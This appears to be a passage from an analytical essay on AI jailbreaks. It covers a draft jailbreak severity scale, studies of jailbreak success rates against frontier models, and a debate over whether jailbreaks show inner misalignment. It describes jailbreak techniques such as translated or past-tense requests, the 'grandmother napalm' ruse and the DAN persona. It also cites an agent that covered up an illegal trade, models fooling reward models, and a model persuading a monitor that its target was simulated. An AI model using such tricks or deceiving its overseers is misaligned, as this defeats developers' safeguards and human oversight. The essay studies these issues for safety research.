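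The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise when, for instance, a narrow and unreliable technique has nonetheless uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a very serious vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in common logging software. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken present-day model finds it, the gain and the severity are both zero because every scanner already detects the flaw. Anthropic points out that the model's behaviour is the same in both cases, and only the baseline of what other tools can find has changed.

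The two jailbreaks' different scores are the clearest sign that the scale measures danger from users. If it measured the model's values, the jailbreaks would score the same, since in both the model complied with a request it was supposed to refuse.

By the same rule, the Amazon finding would probably rate CJS-0, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. A company that has just lost its best product for nearly three weeks over a jailbreak has an interest in a scale that rates that jailbreak as informational. The rule is still defensible, because taking a model away does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it makes the choice of baseline important, and the draft doesn't fully specify the baseline. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that an attacker could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. If assessors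 count a cheaply jailbroken rival among an attacker's existing tools, one company's weak safeguards will lower the severity ratings of other companies' jailbreaks.

The scale also differs from Anthropic's earlier work on weapons, where the company worried about novices and judged jailbreaks almost entirely by their universality. On this scale, a jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain only if it produces expert-level work or speeds up people who are already experts, and breadth is one of four axes.

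The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had proposed different axes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) while Fable 5 was still offline. Under its proposal, the government would judge jailbreaks by universality, depth, "unlocks" and diffusion. Unlocks are close to capability gain, since they cover how dangerous the content is and whether people could already get it. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Depth, which has no counterpart in Anthropic's draft, is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, through a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task by itself. That difference could matter a great deal for cyberattacks, because an agent that stays jailbroken for hours can do much of the work that a single answer leaves to the attacker.

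CNAS also wants officials to reproduce each jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before deciding how to respond. That would have tested Anthropic's main defence in June without relying on Anthropic.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a jailbreak rating system modelled on CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

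### Attackers who make their own jailbreaks

Critics object that the focus on universal jailbreaks fits some attackers much better than others. A universal jailbreak is most valuable to someone who can't make one, because they can copy it from the internet and use it for everything. A group with its own skilled jailbreaker doesn't need one, because it can work out a new approach for each question it gets stuck on.

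Suppose that takes ten hours per question and the project raises 50 questions. The total is 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person. This would deter most lone amateurs, but it's a small part of the work in a weapons programme that takes several people years.

The February challenge gives the objection some support. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question and only four passing the eighth. Because 339 is also the total number of participants, Anthropic probably counted only people who had passed at least one level, so the figure can't be used to calculate a success rate. Still, hundreds of people got a detailed answer about chemical weapons from a system designed to withhold it. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic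 tasks within days. Anthropic maintained in its June statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably considered this one too narrow to qualify.

Anthropic concedes part of the point, since it never claimed that its ASL-3 measures would stop narrow jailbreaks. It replies that the filters are only one of several layers of defense. Finding a jailbreak takes many failed attempts. Participants in the challenge averaged almost 900 chat interactions each, which would stand out on a monitored account. For Fable 5, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can trace attacks and shut them down. Attackers also have difficulty checking the answers they get, and this becomes harder if every question needs a new jailbreak and each jailbreak may distort the reply in its own way.

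These replies are reasonable, but they depend less on the classifiers, which outsiders have attacked for thousands of hours, and more on monitoring, which outsiders have tested much less. They also work less well against a group that spreads its attempts over many accounts or includes a scientist who can spot a bad answer. The draft severity scale has a similar gap, because a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability even when a group has already done that work and has the jailbreak.

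Outside tests of Fable 5 give different impressions depending on what they count. FAR.AI, a research organisation, asked how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes the method as combining publicly available jailbreaks with a few of FAR.AI's own into roughly 1,500 attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them all, while hundreds of universal jailbreaks worked on the other two models. This is good evidence that Fable 5 resists jailbreaks an attacker can find and recombine, but weaker evidence that it would resist a team that patiently develops a new attack against it.

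*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) counted all kinds of harmful answers, including those that gave no one a new capability. An attacking model rewrote 7,826 harmful requests to get them past three Claude models, and an attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. For the two kinds of attack used against all three models, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5, 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. The attacks on Fable 5.1 used a different attacking model, so it is uncertain how much its rate really differs from the other two.

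Fable 5 leads partly because it answered only 56% of the prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When Franco looked only at prompts that got an answer, the more persistent of the two attacks, which keeps revising its prompts, broke both models about 10% of the time. Fable 5's failure rate also varied widely by topic. Attacks succeeded in 0.28% of attempts in cybersecurity, where Anthropic had concentrated its filters, and in 21.7% of attempts to get misinformation.

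## Does the separation hold? The arguments outside Anthropic

Scoring a jailbreak by what the attacker gains makes sense if the attacker is the danger. Many people outside Anthropic have argued about whether a jailbreak also exposes a fault in the model's values, but most discuss language models in general rather than Anthropic's work, and several wrote before Constitutional Classifiers existed. The main exception below is Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has tested Claude's safeguards.

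### Reasons to keep the two apart

The practical reason is that the remedies differ, since banning a customer or calling the police does nothing about a model that misbehaves on its own. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that capability control, which limits the dangerous things a model can do, should be a separate goal from alignment. Developers can apply these limits in the training data, in the training itself, or in the system around the model, for example with input and output filters. *Position* proposes capability control as a guard against accidental failures as well as malicious users, so it draws the line somewhat differently from Anthropic.

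Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that the split is useful for technical work. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he argues that trying hard to prevent misuse will involve much of the work needed to prevent misalignment, because monitoring users and monitoring AIs require much of the same infrastructure. Anthropic's use of classifiers against both supports his argument. But the two problems still differ, because after a classifier flags a problem, the developer has to work out whether to ban a customer or retrain a model.

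Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose also defended the separation in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They wrote that "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method", in reply to people who cited jailbreaks as evidence that AIs are hard to control. A jailbroken model still does what a human tells it to do, whereas people who fear an AI takeover worry about models that stop obeying humans.

The researcher Sam Marks objected to this in a comment under Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He gives the example of a developer who wants a model never to say anything racist, whatever the input. If a little pressure makes it do so, the developer has failed to align the model, even though the attacker has succeeded. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty et al., 2026) likewise treats a jailbreak as a way of aligning the model while it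 is in use. Another commenter on Byrnes's post defended Pope and Belrose, arguing that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, so a human remains in control.

Both sides have a point, because one means control by the user and the other means control by the developer. Pope and Belrose are right that a jailbroken model that obeys its user is no evidence of an AI pursuing its own plans. But the developer has still lost control of the model, and a developer worried about bioweapons would not be reassured that a human is in control if that human is a terrorist.

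Adrià Garriga-Alonso offers a third defence in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). He thinks jailbreaks confuse a model about how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, and that "they don't turn it evil". Garriga-Alonso, a former alignment researcher, left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

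Garriga-Alonso's best evidence comes from an experiment by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. Under pressure from colleagues, a simulated trading agent would make an illegal trade and then cover it up. Instructions that strongly discouraged this behaviour cut its frequency to nearly 0%, while instructions that strongly encouraged it raised the frequency to nearly 100%. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the agent had been guessing what its managers wanted, and behaved well once someone made that clear. This is good evidence against a hidden preference for illegal behaviour. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, where the developer has already made its wishes clear and the attacker tries to override them.

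Garriga-Alonso also expects the confusion to fade as models become more capable, but the FAR.AI research he cites only weakly supports this. He calls the result "basically a wash". Without explicit safety training, larger models weren't consistently more robust. Larger models did learn more efficiently from training on attacks, but attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did.

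### The argument that jailbreaks reveal inner misalignment

When Pope and Belrose published their essay, one critic didn't even defend the argument from jailbreaks. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* dismissed it as "not an argument of the x-risk community", meaning the people who worry that AI could cause human extinction. By February 2026 someone with those worries was making it in earnest. Jérémy Andréoletti's *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026) considers only flagrant requests, such as one for step-by-step instructions for making a nerve agent, and argues roughly as follows:

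1. The rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm is simple. Human writing is full of it, and developers train it in heavily and have strong commercial reasons to get it right.
2. The training signal was correct, since nobody grading answers marked a recipe for sarin as a good one.
3. The model recognises that the request is harmful, apparently even while jailbroken.
4. The model nevertheless complies when someone changes only the form of the request, for instance by translating it into Zulu or putting it in the past tense.

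Andréoletti concludes that the model probably understood the rule but learned narrower substitutes that happened to produce the right refusals in training. For example, a model that had learned to refuse only plainly worded English questions about weapons could get every training example right and still fail to refuse the same questions in Zulu. This is inner misalignment, in which training rewards the right behavior but the model learns something else.

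Andréoletti argues against the view, which Garriga-Alonso shares, that capable models learn human values from text more or less by default. If that view is right, he says, this rule should have been one of the easiest to learn.

For theoretical support he cites *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), which argues that training will not produce a model that fully satisfies its objective, however well developers specify it. The best model of a given design may still be imperfect, the training data are finite, and the training process may not find the best model available. Some gap between intention and result is therefore very hard to avoid, but this is also true of a program that sorts photographs. We can't tell from such a general argument whether the gap in a particular chatbot is trivial or dangerous.

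#### Is the rule simple, and did training cover it?

The rule is simple to state, but a developer can't train a model on flagrant cases alone. The model also has to help chemists, nurses and crime writers, so it learns a balance between helping and refusing. On Cognitive Revolution, Gleave mentions the theory that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness, and that a jailbreak activates the first without the second. This fits Garriga-Alonso's account. But a model should clearly refuse to give a nerve-agent recipe in any language, and one that complies because the request is in Zulu has learned the balance badly.

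The claim about the training signal is sound, but a correct signal only covers situations that appear in training. Gleave points out that safety training has mostly used short conversations because long ones are expensive, and that the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with length. An attacker can therefore fill a long prompt with material unlike anything the model saw in safety training. Marks suggests that models also keep habits from earlier training on web text, such as continuing a passage in whatever way looks plausible. He regards removing these habits as part of alignment.

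These explanations make the failure less mysterious, but they don't contradict Andréoletti, who also says the model has learned a rule that holds only near the training examples.

#### Corrupted or conned?

The most interesting objection was to the premise that the model recognises the harm. One reader compared a jailbroken model to the hero of *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys an alien planet because adults have told him the battle is a simulation. The boy's values may be fine, since he is wrong only about the facts. The reply under Andréoletti's post was that jailbreaks don't generally work this way. We would call a person unethical if someone talked them into murder, without threats or rewards, and they knew throughout that it was very wrong.

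Another commenter answered that many jailbreaks do work by deception. In a well-known old example, the user claims that their recently dead grandmother used to sing them to sleep with a recipe for napalm. If the story were true, repeating the recipe would do no further harm and might comfort a grieving person. On this view, the model has sound values but is "a sucker", and the success of a moral excuse suggests that it has some morality to appeal to.

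But some jailbreaks, such as machine-generated gibberish or translated requests, contain no excuse or false claim. The commenter accepted that some jailbreaks contain these and others don't, and neither side knew which kind was more common.

Gleave's account of FAR.AI's tests has evidence for both. He says many of the most effective techniques resemble social engineering of "a rather credulous individual", which fits the sucker theory. But he also finds that when a jailbroken model reasons in writing before it answers, it is "really hard to get it to shut up about the evil thing" it is about to do, which is hard to explain if the model has simply failed to notice the harm.

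FAR.AI also compared technical questions that mentioned no harmful purpose with questions in which the user said they wanted to hurt people. The models refused essentially all of the openly malicious questions without a jailbreak, but with one they answered them almost as readily as the technical questions. If the jailbreak had worked only by disguising the user's intentions, it should have been noticeably less effective when the user stated them.

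This result favours Andréoletti, with two caveats. Gleave suggests that developers may not have bothered to harden their models against openly stated malice, since a real attacker would just rephrase the question. The universal jailbreaks in this study also all came from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the study provides little evidence about Claude.

#### Whose values are they?

A different objection is that alignment is a property of each character, or persona, that a language model can play, and not of the model as a whole. The helpful, honest assistant is only the default character. Some jailbreaks get the model to play another one, such as DAN, who will "Do Anything Now". The commenter who raised this objection argued that the assistant stays aligned throughout such a jailbreak, and that a different character is answering.

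Andréoletti accepted that it makes more sense to speak of alignment in agents, and that personas are closer to agents than the underlying model is. But he replied that the whole model has to be safe. Alignment by default then requires that it be easy both to train a persona with good values and to make that persona so dominant that realistic attacks can't dislodge it. He considers jailbreaks strong evidence that making a persona this dominant isn't easy. He thinks they are also weak evidence that training one with good values isn't easy, because some jailbreaks work without changing the persona.

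The commenter agreed that today's assistant persona is too easy to dislodge, and pointed to work by Christina Lu and colleagues on stabilising it. So there is little practical disagreement left. A user who gets a nerve-agent recipe has it no matter which persona supplied it, and a developer can't release the good persona without the rest of the model.

But the idea helps explain what has gone wrong, and it has some serious supporters. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, who studies how misalignment arises in trained models, guesses that most of the sophisticated agency in models works through personas, with no alien agent hidden underneath. He also thinks that reward hacking, in which a model games its task to score well, may come from a motive that isn't fully part of the assistant persona. If he is right, some misalignment would remain even in a model that could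 never be pushed out of that persona.

#### Is this only a lack of robustness?

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks as a problem of adversarial robustness, and Andréoletti anticipates this reply in a footnote. He says that calling the problem a robustness failure doesn't fit models that "seem to know the rule and break it anyway". An image classifier that mislabels a doctored photograph of a turtle as a rifle does not detect its error, whereas a jailbroken chatbot may write out why a request is harmful and then grant it.

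The footnote is persuasive only for those cases. "Robustness failure" is still a good description when a false story deceives the model or an odd string of characters keeps it from recognizing the harm. The two labels can also apply to the same failure, since a model may fail under attack because it learned a poor substitute for the rule.

How much "misalignment" is meant to imply also matters. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that people often use the term for behaviours that differ in seriousness and purpose. Andréoletti's argument, if it succeeds, shows that a model has learned a rule badly, but not that the model wants anything for itself or would do harm without a user asking.

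One commenter put the objection more mildly, saying that jailbreaks show that alignment is imperfect but don't show how perfect it needs to be. Another pointed out that a defence isn't hopeless just because some input defeats it. Every encrypted file has such an input, the password, and encryption works because the password is too hard to find.

Jailbreaks have become harder to find since the early chatbots. Andréoletti describes a cycle in which developers patch one trick, others appear, and each new model is jailbroken within a couple of days. Gleave, however, says that his team now needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the leading OpenAI and Anthropic systems. Those systems include filters, but he adds that some of the best models have become hard to jailbreak even without them. Andréoletti allows for such progress, arguing that even a complete solution would be only weak evidence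 that alignment is easy, since it would have taken years of trial and error. That is a fair point about ease, but it makes his argument less about whether models can acquire good values than about how much work it takes.

### When an AI does the jailbreaking

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) connects jailbreaks to alignment by considering attacks from an AI rather than a person. The paper is about machine learning in general, not Anthropic's filters. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI use other AIs to help train or check it. A common helper is a reward model, which stands in for a human judge and scores the main model's answers during training. If the helper has the kind of weakness that jailbreakers exploit in chatbots, the main model can exploit it too.

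The main model can learn to fool the scorer without intending to, because training pushes it towards whatever earns a high score. For example, reward models for text can give high scores to gibberish, so developers have to penalise the main model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

FAR.AI doubted that greater ability would remove such weaknesses. Its researchers had trained an opponent to exploit the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human, and still won 76% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

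FAR.AI rated the risk high when a developer uses the helper's scores to train the main model, and low to medium when the helper only audits the main model, because the main model then gets no direct reward for deceiving the helper. But if a developer keeps adjusting the main model until it passes the audit, some of the pressure to deceive the helper returns.

FAR.AI was much less worried about weaknesses in the main model. It wrote that a model that is aligned but exploitable "would not necessarily pose a danger", but it also warned that a powerful state might trick a well-meaning AI into acting against people's interests. This partly supports Anthropic's separation, since a chatbot can be exploitable without being misaligned. But an exploitable reward model can help produce a misaligned chatbot, and an exploitable monitor can fail to catch one, as happened when Claude Mythos 5's reasoning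 persuaded a monitor that its target was simulated.

In 2023, FAR.AI put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world at 20%. Gleave has since become more hopeful about one part of the problem, stopping models from giving detailed harmful help over many exchanges. After a decade of expecting attackers to win, he now thinks defenders have the advantage there, because an attacker has to keep the model cooperating coherently for thousands of words without any monitor noticing.

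That reasoning doesn't fully apply to reward models, because an AI exploiting one needs only a high score, not a long and coherent collaboration. Gleave also has a reservation about probes, which Anthropic uses in its newer filters. A probe relies on the same activations as the model it guards, so an input that distorts them may defeat both at once.

### Does preventing misuse require a robust model?

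Some researchers doubt that developers need to solve robustness even to prevent misuse. O'Gara (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, argued that models that reliably refuse harmful requests would make attacks such as bioterrorism less likely. A commenter on the post proposed instead that developers remove dangerous biology from the general model's training data, offer it only through a separate, closely watched service, and ban and report anyone who misused that service.

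The reply included a useful calculation. Suppose a bioweapons project needs 100 answers, and the monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each harmful question. If those chances are independent, the probability of catching the user before the project is finished is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

or more than 99%. The company would need human reviewers for only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries. Independence is again a generous assumption, but the proposal makes it safer by not letting users find out that a monitor has flagged them until the ban arrives, so that they can't learn what works.

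O'Gara answered that the monitors are themselves AI models, so the plan still needs some robustness. The alternative is for people to read everything. If a user sends 300 queries a month and each takes 15 seconds to read, a reviewer would spend 75 minutes a month on that user. Even at $5 an hour, that costs $6.25, nearly a third of a $20 subscription.

They ended up disagreeing mostly about how much robustness a monitor needs, and the reply makes a good case that a mediocre one can help a lot if attackers can't practise on it. Bans are the weak part of the plan because, as Gleave notes, resellers make it cheap to replace a banned account. Gleave suggests requiring a minimum deposit so that each ban costs the attacker money.

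### What a working filter tells us about the model

Classifiers and monitors don't change the model, so they can block attacks whether the model has sound values but is easily fooled, or has learned only a crude imitation of the rule its developers intended. Garriga-Alonso and Andréoletti could therefore predict the same low rate of successful attacks on a filtered Claude, and observing that rate wouldn't show which of them is right. A jailbreak that gets past the filters wouldn't show this either, unless we also know why the model complied.

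Testing the model without its filters would be more informative, especially if the tests disguised requests without changing their facts. If the model kept refusing in languages and formats its safety training had never covered, Andréoletti's claim that it learned only narrow substitutes would look much weaker.

Even that evidence would have limits. Evans tried to repair models that harmful training had made misaligned, for instance by adding good data or further corrective training. According to Qureshi, the models then looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often came back when a prompt resembled the setting where they had learned it. One model, trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes, generally behaved well but still went wrong on prompts similar to the harmful recipes.
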